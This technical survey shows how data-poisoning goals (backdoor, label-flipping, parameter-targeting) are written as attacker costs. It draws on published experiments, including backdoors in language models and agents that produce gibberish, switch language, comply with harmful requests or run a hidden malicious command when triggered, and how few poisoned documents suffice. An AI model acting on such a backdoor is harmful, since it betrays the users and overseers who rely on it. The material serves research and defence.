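# Backdoor, label-flipping and parameter-targeting poisoning attacks: how the attacker's goal is written as a cost

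## Poisoning a learned model, and the attacker's goal as a cost

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the data, somebody else trains a model on it in the usual way, and the resulting model behaves in a way that serves the attacker's goal. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first such attacks to computer security, with one in 2006 against software that generated signatures for computer worms and another in 2008 against spam filters. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) adds real-world cases, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its conversations with the public.

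Attackers who poison a model can have different goals. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to make a chosen prediction on inputs that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker wants a chosen prediction on particular ordinary inputs, without a trigger. In a parameter-targeting attack, the attacker wants the model's parameters to be close to chosen values. Each goal can be written as a cost, a number computed from the trained model that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. One can then compare the costs two attacks achieve, or ask how low any attack could push the cost.

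### Training, and tampering with it

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, written together as θ. A training item is a pair (x, y), where x is an input such as a photograph and y is its label, the answer the model ought to give. A loss function ℓ(θ, (x, y)) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on that item. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over a dataset D of n items:

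M(D) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ, yᵢ))

M is the learner, the whole procedure that turns a dataset into parameters. Many learners add a penalty on large parameters to the loss. Neural network training minimizes the loss only approximately. It starts from random parameters, then repeatedly takes a small batch of items and makes a small change to θ to lower the loss on that batch. Whether the minimization is exact or approximate, each item can have some influence on the final θ, which the attacker exploits.

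Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The learner fits a straight line to the number of frozen days on Lake Mendota, in the American Midwest, for each year from 1900 to 2000. On the clean data, the slope is −0.1, so the lake loses about one frozen day every ten years. A hypothetical attacker wants to hide this warming trend by making the slope zero or more, and may change the yearly counts but not the years.

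The best way to flatten the line depends on how the attacker measures the changes to the data. If the attacker wants to keep the sum of the squared changes small, Mei and Zhu's solution spreads the tampering over 100 of the 101 counts. It takes about five days off the count for 1900, adds about five to the count for 2000, and makes smaller corrections in between. If the attacker instead wants to keep the sum of their sizes small, the solution changes only one year. With a slope of −0.1, that means adding roughly 172 frozen days to 2000, which anybody who looked at the data would notice. Both poisoned datasets give the learner a flat line, though the single-year change also raises the line by about 1.7 days.

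### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

A claim that an attack works, or that a learner resists one, means little without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) specifies what the attacker knows, can change, and wants.

Ma and his co-authors assume an attacker who knows the whole training set and the whole learner, including the distribution of any random noise the learner uses, but not the noise it will actually draw. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who also knows the starting parameters and the order in which the items arrive. Full knowledge is usually called "white-box". Few real attackers have it, but as NIST points out, assuming it lets one test a system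 against the worst case. A guarantee against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less and has the same powers. A successful attack that needs all that knowledge is weaker evidence about what happens in practice.

Other threat models give the attacker much less knowledge and access. The backdoor attacker in *Diversity Matters* (2026) can read the released training set but does not know the victim's model architecture or training procedure. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the attacker can only put material on the web, like any other user, and neither knows nor controls which pages will end up in a language model's training data.

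In the simplest case, the only limit on what the attacker may change is the poisoning budget, k, which is the largest number of training items the attacker may change. Ma and colleagues let the attacker rewrite an item's features (the input x), rewrite its label, add an item or delete one, and each of these uses one unit of k. Mei and Zhu instead measure the budget by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned datasets, which is the number of items that appear in only one of them. Strictly, a replaced item then counts twice, because the old item is gone and a new one has been added. A budget of ten therefore allows ten replacements under the first definition and five under the second.

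Limiting the number of altered items also doesn't limit how far each one may move. Sosnin and colleagues therefore distinguish a bounded case, in which the attacker may alter up to a set number of items, each within a fixed distance of its original, from an unbounded case, in which the attacker may replace those items with unrelated ones within the range of possible inputs. In the lake example, an attacker who may write any number can flatten the line by changing one count (k = 1). If no count may move by more than three days and the slope is exactly −0.1, even changing all 101 years will not flatten it. So a threat model that gives k but no limit on the size of a change describes a strong attacker, even when k is tiny.

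Some threat models restrict the kind of change as well. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker may alter features but not labels, perhaps because human experts assign the labels. In label-only poisoning, the attacker changes only the labels. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, like many other works, calls this manipulation a "label-flip" attack, but here "label-flipping attack" refers to a goal. An attacker can use the manipulation without having the goal, and vice versa.

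Many papers state the poisoning budget as a share of the training set. *Diversity Matters* sets it at rN items, rounded down, where r is the poisoning rate and N is the total number of training items. A rate of 1% on 50,000 items therefore allows 500 poisoned items. The poisoning ratio, as defined here, divides by the number of clean items alone, which gives 500/49,500, or about 1.01%. The difference is negligible at such low rates, but with 500 poisoned and 500 clean items, the share is one half and the ratio is 1.

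The budget covers only training data. A backdoor attacker must also get the trigger into an input once the model is in use, and NIST says backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data. An attack with a small k may therefore still assume access to inputs that is hard to get.

In federated learning, many users train one shared model without handing over their data. The server sends out the current model, each selected user trains it further on local data and returns the resulting change, and the server averages those changes into a new model. In *Certified Robustness for Free in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, a 2021 workshop paper, Xie, Long and colleagues let k count either users or single items, which they call instances. One hostile user can poison everything on their own device, so k = 1 in users may mean thousands of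 poisoned items. In the experiments, the share of poisoned data held by each hostile user was a separate setting, and raising it made the attack stronger at the same k, so two results with equal k can describe attackers of very different strength.

### The general problem

What the attacker wants enters as the attack cost, C(θ), which measures how far a trained model with parameters θ is from the attacker's goal. Lower is better for the attacker. Ma and colleagues then write the attacker's problem as follows:

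choose D', within k changes of D, to minimise J(D') = E[C(M(D'))]

D is the clean dataset, and D' is the poisoned one, the only part of the formula the attacker chooses. M(D') is the set of parameters the learner produces from D', and C(M(D')) is the attack cost of the resulting model. E is the average over any randomness in training, so J(D') is the expected attack cost.

Because M is itself a minimisation, this is a bilevel problem, in which the attacker searches over datasets and, for each candidate dataset, the learner searches over parameters. Mei and Zhu put training-set attacks in this form in 2015 and noted that such problems are NP-hard in general. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) still starts from this form. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual approach as a loop of training the model until its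 loss settles, adjusting the poisoned items based on the result, and training again.

Some authors have the attacker maximise a measure of success instead of minimising a cost. Sosnin and colleagues, for example, use measures such as the number of test errors. Negating the measure turns it into a cost without changing the problem.

The cost is averaged because most learners would not produce the same θ twice. Starting parameters are random, the order of the items is often random, and some learners add noise on purpose. The attacker has to fix D' before any of this happens, so the attacker cannot minimise the cost of one particular outcome and minimises the average instead. Ma and colleagues say this distinguishes their formulation from earlier ones, which assumed a deterministic learner. Sosnin and his co-authors return to the deterministic case by fixing the random seed, the number that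 determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. M(D') then has a single value and no average is needed, but their guarantees hold only for that seed.

Estimating an average cost also takes work. Xie and colleagues trained their model 1,000 times to do it. The average also doesn't show how much the cost varies between runs. An expected cost of 0.5 may mean a cost of 0.5 in every run, or a perfect attack with a cost of 0 in half the runs and a cost of 1 in the others. That difference might matter a good deal to an attacker who gets only one try, or to a defender who trains only one model.

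An attacker who can only post material on the web cannot be certain even of D', because nobody can predict which pages the trainer will collect. The natural extension is to average the cost over data collection as well as training.

Deliberate noise matters here because of differential privacy, the property that Ma's and Xie's papers both build on. A learner is differentially private at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D' that differ in one item and any set S of possible models,

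P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D') ∈ S)

At ε = 0.1, changing one item can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely than it was. The definition concerns privacy because it limits what a finished model can reveal about any one person's data. The same limit holds when the item belongs to an attacker, so it can be used to derive a lower bound on J. In federated learning, the two datasets may differ by one user's entire data instead of one item.

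### Three costs and where they came from

Xie and colleagues defined a cost for each of the three goals. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₘ are the test inputs on which the attacker scores the model, δ is the trigger, y* is the target label (the prediction the attacker wants) and θ* is the target model (the parameters the attacker wants).

Backdoor attack: C(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ + δ, y*))

Label-flipping attack: C(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ, y*))

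Parameter-targeting attack: C(θ) = ½ ‖θ − θ*‖²

The backdoor and label-flipping costs are average losses like the one the learner minimises, but with labels chosen by the attacker. The parameter-targeting cost is half the squared distance between the trained parameters and the ones the attacker wants.

Ma and colleagues had already given three examples of attacker goals in 2019. The first was parameter targeting, in the same form as above. In the second, label targeting, the attacker chooses a set of evaluation inputs, assigns each a desired label, and seeks a low loss on that set. The third, label aversion, keeps the true labels but negates the loss, so the attacker gains whenever the model does badly on those inputs, whatever it predicts instead.

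Xie and his co-authors took parameter targeting from that paper but left out label aversion. Their backdoor and label-flipping costs are both special cases of label targeting with one target label for every input, and they differ only in whether the inputs carry a trigger. The 2021 paper presents its three costs as examples and does not suggest that they cover every goal an attacker could have. None of them covers an attacker who simply wants a useless model.

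*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work that appeared at a security conference in November 2023, keeps the backdoor and label-flipping costs from the earlier list in its main text and leaves out parameter targeting. It also renames C from "attack cost" to "attack inefficacy", though the notation table in its appendix still uses the old name. The two remaining formulas are unchanged, so both names refer to the same quantity.

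### Two senses of "cost"

The new name removes an ambiguity, because the literature on poisoning commonly uses "cost" in two senses, sometimes for closely related problems. It can mean what the attacker spends on the attack, as in ordinary speech, or how far the trained model remains from the attacker's goal. C(θ) is a cost in the second sense, and "cost" has that meaning in the rest of this report.

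Mei and Zhu avoided this problem by separating the attacker's "risk", which is low when the trained model suits the attacker, from the attacker's "effort", which grows with the changes to the data. The attacker minimises the sum of the two. In the lake example, the risk is zero once the slope reaches zero and infinite before that, so only the effort is left to minimise. The spread-out attack and the single-year attack have the same risk, but they minimise effort under different definitions.

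Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study language models trained on preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. They use "attack cost" for the number of labels an attacker flips, and look for the smallest number that steers the model to a chosen target. The goal is fixed and the attacker makes as few changes as possible, whereas in the general problem above the number of changes is capped and the attacker gets as close to the goal as possible. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) also fixes the goal, as a yes-or-no condition that the trained model must satisfy, and the attacker looks for a small change to the data that achieves it.

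Confusing the two senses can reverse the meaning of a result. A high attack cost in the sense of C means that the attack has largely failed, whereas in Kusaka et al.'s sense it means that the attack reaches its target but needs many flipped labels to do so. A lower bound on the attack cost is good news for the defender in either sense, but in the first it bounds how close an attacker with a given budget can come to the target, and in the second it bounds how many labels an attacker with a given target must flip.

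### Changing the data and changing the weights

In the general problem, the attacker can affect the model only through M. NIST calls attacks of this kind, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, "data poisoning". It uses "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters (also called weights). A supplier who inserts malicious code into a model commits model poisoning, as does a contractor who tampers with a model they were hired to train. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes the second case, in which customers send their data to a third party because they lack the computing power to train a model themselves.

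An attacker who can write the weights directly has a much easier problem than a data poisoner. To hit a target model θ*, they replace the trained parameters with θ*, which makes C exactly zero. A data poisoner with the same goal has to find training data that leads an unmodified learner to θ*, and there may be no such data within the budget.

Federated learning makes it harder to separate data poisoning from model poisoning, because a user who controls a device controls both its data and the update it sends. In the 2023 threat model, a hostile user may change local features and labels and may also alter the local model before submitting it, but cannot control the server or other users' training. For example, the user may multiply the update by a large factor so that it outweighs everyone else's in the average. In the 2021 experiments, raising this factor from 1 to 50 or 100 made little difference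 to the attack cost, because the server limited every update to the same maximum length and added noise before using it. For the same reason, the privacy guarantee for whole users still holds when a user alters the update. A bound for k hostile users that relies on this guarantee therefore covers altered updates as well as altered data, whereas a bound for k altered training items does not cover a user who rewrites the weights.

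## Writing down a backdoor attack

Of the three costs, the backdoor cost is the one that scores the model on triggered inputs against the target label y*:

C(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ + δ, y*))

The inputs x₁ to xₘ are ordinary test inputs not used in training, such as photographs of stop signs. A computer stores an image as a list of pixel values. The trigger δ is a second list of the same length, with zeros everywhere except where the pattern goes, so xᵢ + δ is the same photograph with the pattern on it. The loss compares the model's prediction with y*, the label the attacker chose, and the formula doesn't use the true labels. If the attacker chose "speed limit", the loss is low when the model classifies the altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

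For a classifier, ℓ is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label in question. On a triggered input, the loss for y* is about 0.01 if the model gives y* a probability of 0.99, and about 6.9 if that probability is 0.001.

With this loss, a low cost guarantees that the attack works on most triggered inputs. Whenever the model predicts a label other than y*, that label is at least as probable as y*, so p is at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails is therefore at most C(θ)/0.69, and a cost of 0.069 means that the attack succeeds on at least 90% of them. However, an attack that works on most inputs can still have a high cost. If the loss is near zero on 99 inputs out of 100 and the model gives y* a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ on the last one, the attack succeeds on 99% of inputs but the cost is about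 0.5.

The measured success rate also depends on the choice of test inputs. If a tenth of them already belong to the target class, a model trained on clean data will predict y* on about a tenth of the triggered inputs. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, avoid this by measuring success only on inputs from the other class, which the attacker wants the model to misclassify.

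### Triggers that are not patterns of pixels

Addition suits digital images, but nobody can add a phrase to a sentence by summing numbers, and a sticker on a real stop sign changes size and angle as the camera moves. The formula covers such cases if a function T, which turns an input into its triggered version, replaces the addition:

C(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (T(xᵢ), y*))

For a pixel pattern, T(x) is x + δ. For text, T might put a phrase in front of the prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a language model that answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user when the trigger phrase comes before the question. The target here changes with the question, so y* is a function of x. For a physical trigger, T can include a random size and angle, and the cost is then an average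 over those too.

Some triggers are properties that an input either has or lacks. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defines the trigger with a function that returns 1 if an input has the backdoor property and 0 otherwise. The cost is then the average loss over inputs for which the function returns 1. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the property is the length of the input. After training on 90 poisoned samples, a model with four billion parameters gave the attacker's output on an average of 91% of triggered inputs.

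This second definition also affects the threat model. NIST's point that backdoor attackers need control over test inputs holds only if someone has to add the trigger to them. If the trigger is a property that ordinary inputs sometimes have, victims' own inputs will sometimes activate the backdoor.

### How training lowers the cost

Suppose the attacker adds triggered items labelled y* to the training data, so that they make up a share r of the whole. The learner still minimises the average loss, which now has two parts:

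(1 − r) × (average loss on clean items) + r × (average loss on triggered items labelled y*)

The second part is the backdoor cost, computed on training inputs instead of test inputs. The learner therefore lowers the attacker's cost in the ordinary course of training. If the model generalises from the triggered images it has seen to new ones, as it does with clean images, the cost on test inputs falls too. (An attacker can also install some backdoors by changing labels alone.)

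Gu and his co-authors ran the first image backdoor experiments on this principle, using handwritten digits. Their trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a corner that is dark in all the original images. They put the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, relabelled the copies and retrained a standard network on the enlarged dataset.

In one version of the attack, the attacker wanted the network to read each triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of clean test digits, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network. It gave the attacker's label for all but 0.56% of triggered digits. In another version, the attacker wanted one digit read as another specific digit. The researchers tried all 90 pairs, and the network never failed to give the attacker's label on more than 0.09% of triggered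 images.

They then tested the attack on photographs of US traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs in 90.3% of cases with a yellow square as the trigger, 94.2% with a picture of a bomb and 93.7% with a flower. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck to it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that the trigger can work on a physical object, but not how often it does.

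The attacker in *BadNets* is stronger than a data poisoner. A customer pays someone else to train a network, and that trainer may alter the data, the training settings or the parameters. The experiments relied mainly on poisoned data, but some of the digit attacks also required changes to settings such as the step size before training would converge. The reported success rates therefore don't quite show what an attacker who can change only the data could achieve.

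### What the formula leaves out

The backdoor cost depends only on what the model predicts when the trigger is present. A model that predicts y* for every input therefore has a cost of almost zero, and can have the same cost as a well-hidden backdoor. But such a model is useless, and anyone who tested it on a few clean inputs would reject it.

Most descriptions of backdoor attacks treat normal behaviour as part of the goal. In *BadNets*, the customer tests the finished network on held-out data and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold, so the attacker has to meet that threshold. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, use the same feature to separate backdoors from untargeted poisoning, which aims to make a model worse in general. One can put the requirement into the cost by adding a second term:

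C(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (T(xᵢ), y*)) + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ, yᵢ))

The new term is the average loss on the same inputs without the trigger, scored against their true labels yᵢ. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the attacker cares about this clean loss. Setting λ = 0 gives the original cost. With λ = 1, the attacker would accept an increase in clean loss only for an equal or larger fall in triggered loss.

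On a task with ten equally common classes, a model that always gives y* a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest evenly among the other classes has a triggered loss of 0.001 and a clean loss of about 8.2. A second model gives y* a probability of 0.9 on triggered inputs and the true label a probability of 0.9 on clean ones, so both its losses are about 0.105. At λ = 1, the second model is far better for the attacker, with a cost of 0.21 against 8.2. But if λ is below about 0.013, the first model has the lower cost, even though it predicts y* for every input. The attacker therefore needs a fairly large λ if the victim tests the model carefully, but can use a small one if the victim never tests it.

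The learner's own objective has the same form. Dividing the two-part loss above by r gives the triggered loss plus (1 − r)/r times the clean loss, so the poisoned dataset fixes λ at the ratio of clean to poisoned examples. λ is 99 when 1% of the data is poisoned and 1 when half is. This is consistent with the digit experiments, where a larger share of triggered images lowered the error on triggered inputs and raised it on clean ones. However, a large network can often bring both losses close to zero, and then the weight between them makes little difference.

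Papers differ in which term they multiply by the weight. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) distinguishes the risk of errors on clean inputs, the risk that the backdoor fails, and the "perceivable" risk that a person or a program notices the poisoned data. *FRIB* (2022) adds these up as clean risk + λ₁ × backdoor risk + λ₂ × perceivable risk. A large λ₁ therefore means the attacker cares relatively little about clean behaviour, which is the opposite of what a large λ means above.

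*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) defines a successful attack as one where the clean risk and the backdoor risk are both about as low as the clean risk of a model trained on unpoisoned data. Under this definition, lower risk on triggered inputs cannot make up for higher risk on clean ones, as it always can to some extent in a weighted sum of the two.

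The second term, the clean loss, is needed to show that a backdoor works, but not to prove a lower bound on the attacker's cost. Losses of this kind are never negative, so adding the clean term can't lower the total. If no attack within a budget can push the triggered loss below some floor, the same floor holds for the two-term cost, whether the bound covers one trigger or every trigger in a set. A low triggered loss alone doesn't show that a backdoor works, because the model may have a low loss for the same reason as the useless model.

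### The two figures to report

Losses are hard to compare between models, so most studies report rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the prediction the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) names these as the two primary metrics but calls the second "benign accuracy". In the example with the capital of Peru, a working backdoor has a success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

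Clean accuracy and attack success rate should both be compared with the same measurements from an honestly trained model. A clean accuracy of 0.88 could be excellent or terrible depending on the task. The comparison is easier to forget for the attack success rate. In a further traffic-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network to give a random wrong label whenever the yellow square was present, and its accuracy on those images was 1.3%. The square also lowered the honest network's accuracy, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so some errors on those images would occur without a backdoor and shouldn't be counted as the attack's effect.

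Seddik and Seddik derive both rates exactly for a single artificial neuron that separates two clouds of points. Let S be the distance from the midpoint between the clouds to the centre of either one, in standard deviations of the noise, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. Without poisoning, clean accuracy is Φ(S), and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes succeeds with probability Φ(−S), the ordinary error rate. For S = 2, these are 97.7% and 2.3%. A trigger that makes inputs look more like the target class succeeds more often, even against a clean model, and almost always if it is strong enough. Seddik and Seddik do not count this as a backdoor, since the attacker has poisoned nothing.

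They also show that poisoning a fraction π of one class changes clean accuracy only by order π², so cutting π from 1% to 0.1% makes the change roughly a hundred times smaller. If this carries over to larger models, a backdoor that poisons little data would leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, so unchanged accuracy should not reassure a defender.

Clean accuracy can also hide a large loss on a single class. The network with the bomb trigger lost only 2.9 points of average accuracy, but its accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A model that acts in the world can do what the user asked and add something harmful, and its answers will still count as correct. Evaluating such models also requires the false activation rate, which is the share of untriggered inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears anyway.

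### A near-constant number of documents

The same formula applies to language models if y* is text. When the attacker wants one exact string, the loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model assigns to that string. When many different outputs would achieve the attacker's goal, researchers have to score the behaviour in some other way.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

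The attack's score was how much adding the trigger to ordinary prompts raised the perplexity of each model's output. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

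Souly and colleagues found much the same with other behaviours. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, regardless of their share. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples needed. According to a formula they fitted to these runs, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned samples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger. They caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

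These figures describe models straight after the poisoned training, and later training can weaken a backdoor. After Souly's team fine-tuned a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on at least 100 German questions with English answers, the language-switching trigger worked less than 30% of the time. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, similar training brought the success rate close to zero. Companies normally train a chat model further after pretraining, the first and longest stage, so the result for 250 documents does not show that a backdoor would reach users.

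### A backdoor that survives clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether one could in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. In their study, the learner M is the whole training pipeline. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which about 0.1% were poisoned. Three further stages of training on clean data then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The attacker wanted the finished agent to run a particular malicious command when the trigger was present.

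One of their triggers was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the user's own request might well include. The table gives success rates after all the training, averaged over three training runs, for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned text they tried.

| Model size | Common trigger, at least once in 32 samples | Common trigger, single sample | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 samples | Rare trigger, single sample |
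|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu's team emphasises the success rates over 32 samples. A language model's output is partly random, so they ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. They argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and that the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable for an attacker who gets many attempts. The largest agent's rate is 92.7% by this measure, but its chance of misbehaving on a given run is 50.9%. The gap is wider for the smaller models, and at 1.7 billion parameters the 32-sample rate is nearly five times the single-run rate.

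Neither rate can be calculated from the other. If every sample had the same independent 10.9% chance of success, 32 samples would include at least one success 97.5% of the time. The measured figure was 51.9%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or certain training runs. Success over 32 samples did vary between training runs at this model size, from 24.4% to 83.5% depending on the random seed.

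False activations were rare. On a standard set of shell tasks without a trigger, the finished agents never produced the malicious command. On trigger-free versions of the prompts for the rare trigger, it appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. The headline success rates are counted over 32 samples. Counted the same way, the command appeared for up to 1.0% of these trigger-free prompts, still well below the 10.5% for the largest model with the rare trigger. The poisoned agents were also about as capable as clean ones. At 4 billion parameters, they got the first word of the command right in 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for an unpoisoned agent.

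For the larger models, clean training after pretraining did not remove the backdoor, and attack success rose with model size throughout the range tested. Frontier models have far more than 4 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, but lacked the resources to test this.

### Stating the budget as a count or a share

Souly and colleagues give their budget as 250 documents, whereas Hu and colleagues give theirs as 0.1% of the tokens. The choice of unit can make the same attack look easy or hopeless. On a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, over 600 times as much text as Souly's 250 documents contained. An attack that needs a fixed share of the training set gets harder as training sets grow, but one that needs a fixed number of documents doesn't, and a larger training set may give the attacker more places to insert them.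 Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should analyse poisoning by the number of poisoned documents.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the two quantities separately. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, so that a trigger would make the model take a hidden malicious action. They counted a backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. At one setting, four runs that differed only in the seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

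The ratio of poisoned to clean data affected how the models behaved on untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. In terms of the two-term cost, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the triggered loss became low, and the ratio determined whether the model kept its clean behaviour. A poisoning ratio above 1 corresponds to a λ below 1 in the learner's objective, so it makes sense that clean behaviour suffers there.

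Neither number is enough if clean data can strengthen the attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 would make the network classify it as a 7. It did 9.8% of the time. The rate rose to 60.5% when they kept the same 500 poisoned images and added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set.

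Their explanation is that every 0 to 4 in the first training set had both a patch and the label 7, so the network could learn that those digits are sevens and ignore the patch. With the added images, only the patch could explain the label. A test on patched digits from 0 to 4 would presumably have shown a high success rate with either training set, so the result also depends on which inputs are averaged.

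Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a language model with 8 billion parameters. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the trigger never made the model answer in German, but it did so 72.0% of the time when 100,000 clean examples were added. When they fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the attack succeeded most often with 30% of them poisoned and never with all of them poisoned.

This need not contradict Souly's results. In the Llama experiments, Souly's team included one clean harmful request, with a refusal, for every poisoned one. The model therefore always had examples that isolated the trigger, while the amount of unrelated data varied. Clarke and colleagues got their strongest effects from clean examples that closely matched the poisoned ones.

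Poisoning 250 documents is not always enough. When Hu and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents into the pretraining data, the finished agents never ran the malicious command at any of the three model sizes. The behaviour was more specific than gibberish, and it had to survive much more training. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success over 32 samples was 0.6% for the smallest model (poisoned share 0.07%), 20.8% for the middle one (0.025%) and 0.8% for the largest (0.01%). Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data predicts that order, although each figure comes from a single run and the runs in this study varied widely.

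The attacker's budget also includes the strength of the trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's analysis, an attacker can compensate for poisoning fewer items by using a more conspicuous trigger. If the poisoned fraction is cut by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a learner whose internal features stay fixed during training, but only about 3.2 times as strong for one that learns its features, as modern networks do.

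A usable statement of the budget gives the number of poisoned items, the number of clean ones, and how closely the clean items resemble the poisoned ones. Giving both numbers lets readers work out the poisoned share and avoids confusion over the denominator of a "poisoning rate", which differs between *Backdoor Learning* and *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*. The plausible range depends on who the attacker is. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research assumes an outsider who can poison 5% of the data or less without being noticed. A malicious company that builds the model itself could poison all of it, so a defence tested only at low rates has not been tested against that attacker.

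## Writing down a label-flipping attack

Taking the trigger out of the backdoor cost leaves the label-flipping cost:

C(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ, y*))

The attacker still chooses the inputs x₁ to xₘ and the label y*, but nobody has to add anything to an input, so the attacker needs no access to the model once it is in use.

A label-flipping attack is harder to hide than a backdoor because it has no trigger. A backdoored model can have a low loss on both the triggered photographs and the originals, because they are different inputs. A label-flipping attacker wants the model to predict y* on the same inputs whose true label is yᵢ. The probabilities of the two labels add up to at most 1, so their losses add up to at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, on every such input. An attacker who also wants the model to look normal has to measure clean loss on other inputs.

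### Which inputs the attacker chooses

The choice of x₁ to xₘ sets the scope of the attack, which is narrowest when m = 1. Ma and colleagues tried this case on a dataset of 1,598 red wines, where the label is a quality score and the loss is half the squared error. They picked a wine with the lowest score, set y* to the highest possible score, and substantially reduced the cost by altering the records of 100 wines, about 6.3% of the data.

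A wider attack targets a cluster of similar inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes a "subpopulation" attack of this kind, which harms the model's performance on one group while preserving its accuracy on everything else.

The attacker can also choose a whole class. In *GShield* (2025), a paper on federated learning, hostile users want the shared model to classify inputs from a source class as a target class without much damage to its overall performance. The xᵢ are then only a sample of the source class, and the attack has to generalize to unseen members of that class. To attack a single input, the attacker has to know that input, or something very like it, in advance.

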